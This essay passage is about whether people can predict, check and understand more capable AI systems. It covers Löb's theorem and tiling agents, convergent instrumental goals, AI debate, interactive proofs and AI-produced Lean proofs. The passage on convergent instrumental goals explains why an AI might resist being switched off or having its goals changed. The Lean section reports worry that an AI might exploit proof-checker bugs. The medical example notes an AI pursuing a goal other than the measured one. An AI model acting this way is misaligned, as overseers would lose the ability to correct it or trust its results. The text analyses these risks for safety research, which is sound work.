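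People can also use information they could never memorise. For example, developers who have a system's program and a record of its inputs on a disk have everything that determines its behaviour, even if they don't have time to run it. They lose this advantage if the system learns from data they cannot see. Even a small amount of missing information, such as the 128-bit key of a pseudorandom generator, can make a system's choices unpredictable.

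### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents five arguments that making a highly capable AI safe is impossible. In one of them, Yao states as a theorem that a truly safe policy, meaning a rule for what to output in response to every input, requires more incompressible information than any feasible neural network can store. Yao argues that safety consists of many independent and arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, and that a network cannot memorise them all without losing its general ability.

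Whether this is true depends on the size of the rules and the capacity of the network, and Yao estimates neither. A rough calculation suggests the rules might fit. A million unrelated rules of 1,000 bits each, about the length of a sentence, come to a billion bits. If a network with a trillion parameters used 1% of them for rules, at one bit per parameter, it would have room for ten billion bits. There may be many more rules than that, and applying a rule is harder than storing it. But the network could also look up a law when it needed to, as lawyers do.

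The theorem is also hard to reconcile with Yao's definition, which counts a policy as perfectly safe if none of its outputs is harmful. A program that gives the same harmless reply to everything meets this definition and takes one line of code. Yao uses such a function, which outputs 0 for every input, as an example of a safe policy in the proof of another theorem. Such a program would be useless, and making an AI both safe and useful is much harder, but the theorem as stated is only about safety.

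Another of the five arguments is that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. The experiment Yao offers as support conflicts with this claim, because 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold, and a set of measure zero should have produced none.

Yao also defends relying on worst-case results, arguing that a highly capable system with bad goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. The rarity of those situations would therefore offer little protection. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the system already has bad goals.

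Even if the theorem about information were true, it would support a forecast that an AI will eventually break some rule, rather than make the AI unpredictable. The problem might also become less severe as AI systems grew, because a larger network can store more rules.

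## What can be concluded about a stronger agent without predicting its actions

Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win, but not which moves it would play. According to *Vingean reflection*, they based this belief on how the program searched through possible continuations.

Because of Vinge's principle, an AI that designs a more capable successor must also rely on general grounds of this kind. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a paper announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that a theorem of logic prevents the simplest design from working.

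### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who trusts T believes □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every sentence φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T itself can rarely prove this:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove that any proof it has of φ is correct only when it can prove φ itself. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability.

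The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, because it can check the proof. From these two facts and the definition of ψ, T proves φ. T can follow this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, so T proves ψ.
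4. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1.

### The successor problem

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but thinks faster. The agent might reason as follows:

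1. If the successor takes some action b, it has proved in T that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

A human engineer would probably accept step 2, but the agent has to prove it. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, which this reasoning was meant to avoid.

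The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁.

| Generation | Theory the agent uses | Strongest of these theories it can approve in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
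| Third | T₀ | None of them |

The third agent can still approve successors that use only part of ordinary arithmetic. The first agent would have to start with T₉₉ for 100 generations to keep all of ordinary arithmetic.

An agent would face the same obstacle in approving an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not depend on the successor being smarter. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. The obstacle applies only to trust based on proof, and an agent can be confident of things it cannot prove.

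Löb's theorem can even help agents predict each other. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, both programs will find it and cooperate, so Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves φ, so both cooperate. Each program correctly predicts an equally capable opponent without simulating it. This also works for programs that search only proofs up to length k, provided k is large enough.

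### Partial remedies

One solution is for the successor to give its proofs to the original agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a version in which the successor only proves theorems and may not act. The original agent checks each proof and then takes the action itself. The original agent benefits from the successor's ability because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but it has to be involved in every decision. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a related rule for self-modifying software, which requires a proof with every modification so that people can still prove properties of the whole system.

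Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents that act independently. Each agent can prove that it is right to activate the next, and the agents' theories never fall below a chosen strength.

Another approach, called parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified whole number κ. Roughly, each agent has to prove that the world will stay safe for κ steps. It checks the first step itself and trusts its successor's proofs for the following κ − 1. Since κ never takes a definite value, it does not decrease from one generation to the next, and every agent can use the same theory.

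The basic version can handle only goals that break down into separate time steps, such as keeping a building from burning down. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a stronger version that can also handle a task with no fixed deadline, as long as the agent eventually chooses one. Some goals remain difficult for reasons related to the procrastination paradox. An agent must trust its successors enough to build them, but if it trusts them too much, it may never do anything itself. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, and fully trusts its successor to act only if it has proved that the button will be pressed. The agent can then leave the button to its successor, which leaves it to the next, and nobody ever presses it.

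Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their view that the usual model of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, is unsuitable here because the value of a present action depends on what the agent will do later. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of backward induction, which has to plan for every future contingency before choosing the first action. Fallenstein and Soares thought formal proof was the best available model of reasoning about a successor in the abstract, though they doubted real agents would rely on proofs alone.

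Most later work requires less than complete trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that an agent cannot fully certify its successor, and requires only that the successor be approximately trustworthy for a limited time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own code to prove limits on verifying proposed modifications. These limits do not apply if there are finitely many proposals and each evaluation has a time limit.

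An agent can also test a successor. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) asks when an agent that modifies itself on limited evidence can still count on what it learns. The answer is that the set of predictors it could turn into must not be too rich for the available data. For example, suppose an agent chooses among a million possible successors by running each on the same 10,000 randomly chosen test cases. A standard bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no successor's true failure rate exceeds its failure rate on the tests by more than

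√(ln(1,000,000/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. This requires neither a proof that any successor is safe nor a prediction of what it will do in each case. But it holds only if the successor later faces the same mix of cases as in the tests.

### Trust based on probability

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that needs only to be fairly sure of its successor therefore avoids the obstacle, but this does not show that it will trust the successor.

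*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the positive results that were missing. It counts one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. If success depends only on the agent's behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan always produces the same behaviour without the modification.

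Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned every response in advance does not have to trust anything it cannot predict. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses one action at a time also has no reason to modify itself. This agent knows that it will use the same decision rule later, but not what it will choose.

The assumptions are strong. For example, each modification can change only one future response. The agent must also either know or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

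A more realistic theory would have to explain how an agent can have reasonable beliefs about calculations it has not finished. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the best-known attempt. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. A contract on a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The algorithm sets the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

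For example, suppose no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits of π. The price of "this digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents for digits that would take too long to calculate. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could make money by repeatedly selling such contracts.

A logical inductor also learns to defer to its later, better-informed beliefs without knowing what they will be. If it learned that, after much more calculation, it would assign a sentence a probability above 90%, it would now assign that sentence a probability of about 90% or more.

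These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They also say logical induction does not yet support the kind of decision-making their theorems need, although they conjecture that extra conditions would fix this.

### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

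People who have watched an agent succeed in one environment may want to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived exactly how much they can infer, under three assumptions:

1. The agent has a model of cause and effect in the world.
2. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model, and observers can see how much utility each action produced.
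3. It is competent in the original environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action there. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent "grounded".

The observers do not have to be as capable as the agent. They consider every model that fits the data and ask what the agent would do if it had that model. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the observers can rule out at least one action, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one.

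Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observers cannot tell apart:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No |
| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so a competent AI chooses B. Suppose doctors use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with good blood pressure, so the AI could believe various things about them.

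In one model that fits the observers' data, A cures only type 4 and B cures everyone except type 2, so B's success rate is 80% and A's is 20%. In another, A cures everyone except type 1 and B cures only types 1 and 4, so A's success rate is 80% and B's is 40%. Since both models fit the data, the observers cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

It is still possible to bound the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A. Among types 1 and 4, B cures one more type than A. Among the other three, B could cure anywhere from three fewer to three more than A. The AI's estimate is therefore between (1 − 3)/5 = −0.4 and (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8.

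The same reasoning gives a simple rule for cases like this one, in which the choice of treatment does not affect blood pressure. Let q be the share of the original patients who were already in the new condition, and g the advantage of B over A among them. B's advantage in the new environment then lies between

qg − (1 − q) and qg + (1 − q).

In the example, q = 0.4 and g = 0.5. If 80% of the original patients had had good blood pressure and g were the same, the limits would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the AI would certainly choose B. Since g cannot exceed 1, observers can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the original patients were already in the new condition.

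Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. If the AI's model of the original environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the limits widen from −0.4 and 0.8 to about −0.55 and 0.88. The AI might also have learned to pursue an idea of health that differs from the one the observers record. If it counts at least 90% of patients with a good recorded result as healthy, the limits are −0.64 and 0.82. If the observers don't know how the two ideas of health are related, they can't infer anything from the AI's past behaviour about what it will do in the new environment.

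Past behaviour is equally uninformative if the AI knows only that something has changed and the observers don't know what it believes the change is. But watching the AI succeed in several environments helps, because fewer models fit all the data.

Some of the agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the original environment. One standard of fairness is that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues proved that observers can never tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions fail this standard, or even whether it believes they come close to meeting it.

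These limits arise because the predictor lacks information about what the agent believes, so they apply even when the agent is no more capable than the predictor. A superintelligence that had seen a human doctor treat the same patients, and knew nothing else about the doctor, would be just as unsure which treatment the doctor would choose.

Observers can learn more by giving the agent new tasks. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned a model of its environment, and that people can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must bet on whether a lock will open on at most k of 100 attempts or on more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it switches bets when k is about 30, it is acting as if the lock opens about 30% of the time. The recovered model is more accurate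 for agents that are more competent and can handle longer tasks, so in this respect a more capable agent is easier to understand. However, the method works only for environments in which the agent is known to be competent.

### Goals that many agents would share

Bellot and colleagues assumed that observers know at least roughly what the agent wants. Some of its behaviour may be predictable without that knowledge. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will probably find it useful to have more resources, to keep operating, to improve its abilities and to prevent anyone from changing its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. Writers on AI call these aims convergent instrumental goals because agents with different final goals converge on them as a means.

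Suppose an agent can bring about any one of 100 outcomes, and its goal ranks them in a random order. Letting people switch it off now leads to one particular outcome, while staying on lets it choose any of the other 99. Being switched off ranks first in only 1% of cases, so the agent has a reason to stay on under 99% of random goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems in 2021, showing that in many environments keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals.

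This kind of prediction could become more reliable as agents become more capable, unlike predictions of exact moves. A stronger agent is more likely than a weak one to notice that money would help it achieve its goal, and to know how to get some.

The argument's main weakness is that nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. Developers might build an agent that wants to shut down when asked, or one whose goal is so modest that extra resources are not worth acquiring. A theorem about most possible goals does not establish what goals real systems will have. The argument also doesn't predict which resources an agent will acquire or how.

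### Bostrom's forecasts and the limits set by physics

Bostrom had already offered several forecasts of this kind in the 1998 exchange with Vinge. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that the future would depend mainly on what the superintelligence valued. He expected it to have its creators' values, unless they made a serious mistake, and to keep the values it had. It would gradually arrange all the matter it could reach to produce as much as possible of whatever it valued. People could list the values its creators were likely to have and work out where each would lead. He called this the track hypothesis, because each value would set the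 world on a track towards a particular end state.

Bostrom recognised that knowing what a superintelligence values might not be enough to predict the world it would create. If it wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, people might struggle to calculate what arrangement of matter would do so, and might be unable to imagine what living in that world would be like. But they would still know something important about that world, which is that it was arranged to maximise pleasure.

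The track hypothesis also assumes that a superintelligence would keep its values as it redesigned itself and that people would know what those values were. Both assumptions have proved difficult to establish in later work. Research on tiling agents aims to prove the first. The second is difficult because, as the medical example shows, an AI can do well on the goal its developers measure while pursuing a somewhat different one.

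Physics supports some forecasts that need no assumptions about goals. In the same exchange, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is partly predictable if people have reason to consider some possibilities more likely than others, and that one way to find such reasons is to rule out what physics forbids. For example, special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. If so, a superintelligence on Earth would need more than four years to affect even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

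*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists many such limits. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, a region of space can hold only so much information, and measurements can be only so precise. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. For example, if a drug's effects take a year to appear and no simulation can predict them, even a superintelligence will have to wait a year.

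Genewein and colleagues add that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Physics lets us rule out some futures with great confidence, but not most of the ones people care about.

### Whether today's concepts will still apply

In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky rejected this approach. He argued that people who try to imagine life after the singularity keep their ordinary assumptions and add one change. Those assumptions ultimately rest on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and the game theory of mortal beings, and he claimed that none of these would survive. He asked, for instance, whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one distinct agent. If not, economic theory would be of little use for understanding a world of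 superintelligences.

This is a serious objection to some of the forecasts. Bostrom himself limited the forecast about economic behaviour to cases with several independent agents, and he thought there might be only one. The argument from convergent instrumental goals assumes that resources are limited and that an agent keeps the same goal long enough to plan around it. These assumptions seem reasonable, but nobody can prove that they will hold.

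The objection is weaker against the speed of light. Yudkowsky's example of physics being overturned was a basketball in flight, which he described as an enormously wasteful way to use particles that could be computing something. A superintelligence might well stop using matter this way, and basketballs might disappear, but the underlying laws would be the same. Forecasts based on those laws could fail if the laws are wrong, but that is equally true of forecasts about a world without superintelligence.

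In the same piece, Yudkowsky also confidently forecast that the final stage of the singularity would be rapid, that human civilisation would not survive it, and that the Earth and the Sun would be reshaped into computing elements. The last forecast assumes that a superintelligence would want more computing power and need matter to get it.

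## Whether humans could check and understand what they could not predict

Yudkowsky doubts whether today's concepts will survive the singularity, and his doubt applies to understanding as much as to forecasting. The strong claim is that people, like Vinge's goldfish, could neither predict a superintelligence nor understand it. Theorems about prediction do not show that people could never understand what a superintelligence had done, so that part of the claim needs a separate argument.

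### The argument from generality

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson thought that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and that how far they fall below humans on some scale of intelligence mattered little. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, from restricted ones. Humans are already general systems. Hanson added that even some really stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail.

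Damien Sullivan, another participant, put the argument in terms of Turing machines. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation. The difference between a human and a superhuman mind would therefore be like that between an old computer and a new one with more memory and a faster processor. A computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but Sullivan had seen no sign of anything that surpasses computers in the same way. He proposed that all thinking beings can understand the same things, but admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

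The physicist David Deutsch developed a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" because they can invent and criticise explanations on any subject. If they need more speed or memory, they can build machines that supply it. He sees a return to belief in the supernatural in the idea that only a higher mind could explain the world.

Turing proved that universal computers exist, but a person can follow a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment in 1980 in which a man who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand what they process, but the example is also a problem for Sullivan. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program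 by hand would reach its conclusions with no more insight than the man in the room. Some of Searle's critics reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself does not.

Deutsch's version avoids this problem, since inventing an explanation is more than following rules. But nobody has defined "explanation" as exactly as Turing defined computation, or proved a matching theorem about it.

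### Memory, time and missing concepts

Sullivan conceded that there could be ideas with more parts than a human can hold in memory. A reader can store the parts on paper, but probably needs to keep several in mind at once to see how an argument works.

Time also limits how long an explanation a person can read, as well as how much of a faster machine's computation they can simulate. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest adequate explanation of a plan were longer than that, no individual could finish it. A group could divide up the reading, and Hanson pointed out that groups already manage systems too complex for any one member. Sullivan mentioned the Boeing 747, which reportedly no single person fully understands. Whether the manufacturer understands it depends partly on what "understand" means, but its engineers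 can repair the aircraft and predict how a change to the wing will affect it, which is most of what people want from understanding.

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn described a deeper limit. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp the idea of an electron, and more time or paper would not help them. McGinn argued that humans are closed in this way to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

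Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey doesn't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. His objection weakens McGinn's analogy for problems people already discuss, but not for subjects they have never thought to ask about. Closure is hard to test because a mind closed to a subject might not notice the gap. Also, anyone who could describe such a subject well enough to prove that humans cannot grasp it would already understand much of it.

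Closure would not rule out all prediction, either. Hal Finney pointed out on the mailing list in 1998 that a butterfly has no concept of a human being but flies away from large animals, including some people who would have tried to catch it. Its model of humans works fairly well for the few things that matter to it.

People might also get past their limits by enhancing themselves, as Moravec hoped to do. Vinge accepted that an enhanced person might cope easily with the change, but doubted that they would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but when the child learns arithmetic, nobody would say that the embryo has learned it.

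A person who uses a notebook is clearly still the one who understands. It is less clear whether she understands when a machine reads a million pages of plans and gives her a two-page summary. One way to decide is to ask her new questions, such as what would happen if the third step failed, and see whether she can answer without the machine's help. If she can't, she understands the summary but not much of the plan.

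### Interactive proofs

Sometimes people only need to know that an answer is right. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If he is right all 20 times, she can be confident that the balls differ, though she still can't see how.

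In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited computing power. If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above 1/3. The verifier can make the chance of error as small as needed by repeating the process. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar one.

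The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check an enormous sum without adding it up. A tiny example is

g(x, y) = x + 2xy,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The prover claims this total, and the verifier checks it as follows:

1. The prover sends the formula for the sum over y alone, leaving x as an unknown X: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X.
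2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and checks that the results add up to the claimed total. She then picks X at random from the 101 possible values.
3. The prover sends a formula for g at that X, leaving y as an unknown Y.
4. The verifier checks that its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to what the first formula gave. She then picks Y at random, works out g for herself at the two chosen numbers, and compares the result with the prover's second formula.

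The table shows a run in which she picks X = 30 and Y = 7, first with an honest prover and then with one who claims that the total is 5.

| Step | True claim: 4 | False claim: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first formula | 4X | 5X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Its value at X = 30 | 120, or 19 | 150, or 49 |
| Prover's second formula | 30 + 60Y | 30 + 90Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 30 + 90 = 120, or 19 | 30 + 120 = 150, or 49 |
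| Its value at Y = 7 | 450, or 46 | 660, or 54 |
| Verifier's own value of g(30, 7) | 46, so she accepts | 46, so she rejects |

The liar passes every check until the last one. The verifier accepts only formulas that are straight lines, and two different lines agree for at most one of the 101 values. The liar escapes detection only if the verifier picks that value in one of the two rounds, and the chance of this is at most 1 − (100/101)², or about 2%. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, the chance would be less than one in 10¹⁸.

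Anyone can add four numbers without a protocol, but a similar function of 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ values, about 10³⁰. To check their sum, the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. Many logical questions can be written as sums like this. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The sum of a logical formula's values is then the number of ways to make it true.

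Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the protocol, and Adi Shamir used it in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game that can be played on a board of any size. A sufficiently powerful machine could therefore convince a spectator that the first player can force a win from a given position, even on a board far too large for her to analyse.

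A lying prover's capability doesn't affect its chance of fooling the verifier, provided that it cannot foresee or influence the verifier's random choices. In the small example, that chance is 2% whether the prover is a simple program or a superintelligence. In several earlier theorems, by contrast, the capability gap made prediction harder.

A real superintelligence might not be able to play the honest prover, because the prover generally needs enormous computing power, and even a superintelligence might be unable to add 10³⁰ numbers. The spectator also learns very little about Hex, and ends up almost certain of the answer without knowing why it is right. In the small example, the decisive question was about x = 30, a value that is neither true nor false and corresponds to nothing in the original problem.

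### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method for supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. They hope that finding the flaw in a lie is easier than defending the lie.

Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 5,000. It must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The first debater then does the same for that half. After ten rounds one number is left, which the judge can check against the list. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE. They also tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw only six pixels of an image identified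 the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing them.

The opponent in the example can find the wrong subtotal by adding up the numbers itself. In harder cases, a dishonest debater may break a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the bad one, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem with a version of debate in which one AI divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent has, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in those estimates.

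Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who had not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after following a debate between models that had read it, compared with 60% without the debate. In that experiment, the debaters knew more than the judge but did not need to be more capable. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the effect of ability more directly by giving overseers and the models they supervised Elo ratings in four simple games. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% in a wargame.

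Interactive proofs need a question precise enough to write as a formula, such as whether the first player wins a game. Whether a plan will be good for people is not that precise, so a debate about it relies on the judge's opinion instead. The theorem about perfect debaters then guarantees only that they will lead the judge to whatever she would conclude by her own standards, including any mistakes in them.

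### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether experts could learn something new from a stronger machine. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it passed two tests. Training on examples of it had to help a weaker network choose better moves in new positions, which suggested the idea was teachable. It also had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than a collection of human games, which suggested the idea was new to people.

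Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the selected ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters had become better at predicting a program that could easily beat them. The new puzzles also served as the test suggested above for the woman with the summary, since nobody could pass by remembering a solution. But there were only four players, and each was compared only with their own earlier score, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The selection also favoured ideas that a weaker player could learn, so it would probably have excluded any ideas of AlphaZero's that no human could learn.

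### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides a larger test, because in 2026 AI systems began to solve its most famous problems. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. As with an interactive proof, a weak checker can verify the work of a strong prover, but the Lean checker has to go through the whole proof.

People have already understood some AI proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) describes a proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies by more than a trivial amount, at least one variable must have a noticeable effect on it, and the minimum size of that effect depends on d and not on the number of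 variables. This implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on most inputs for a certain class of yes-or-no problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, and experts have read and understood the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

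In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the approximations that a standard method gives for many optimisation problems. Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate. The certificate shows that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how well anyone understands it.

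The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take almost 600 days to read at one line a second, eight hours a day.

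Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. It lists four conditions: the Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it, the code compiles, it proves exactly that version, and the proof is valid. Software can check the last three. For the first, experts in Lean and number theory had to read the Lean version and agree that it was the right one. This was comparatively easy because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained it.

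The checkers themselves can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, partly because AI had become so good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

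So people knew within a day that the hypothesis was true, but they did not know why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

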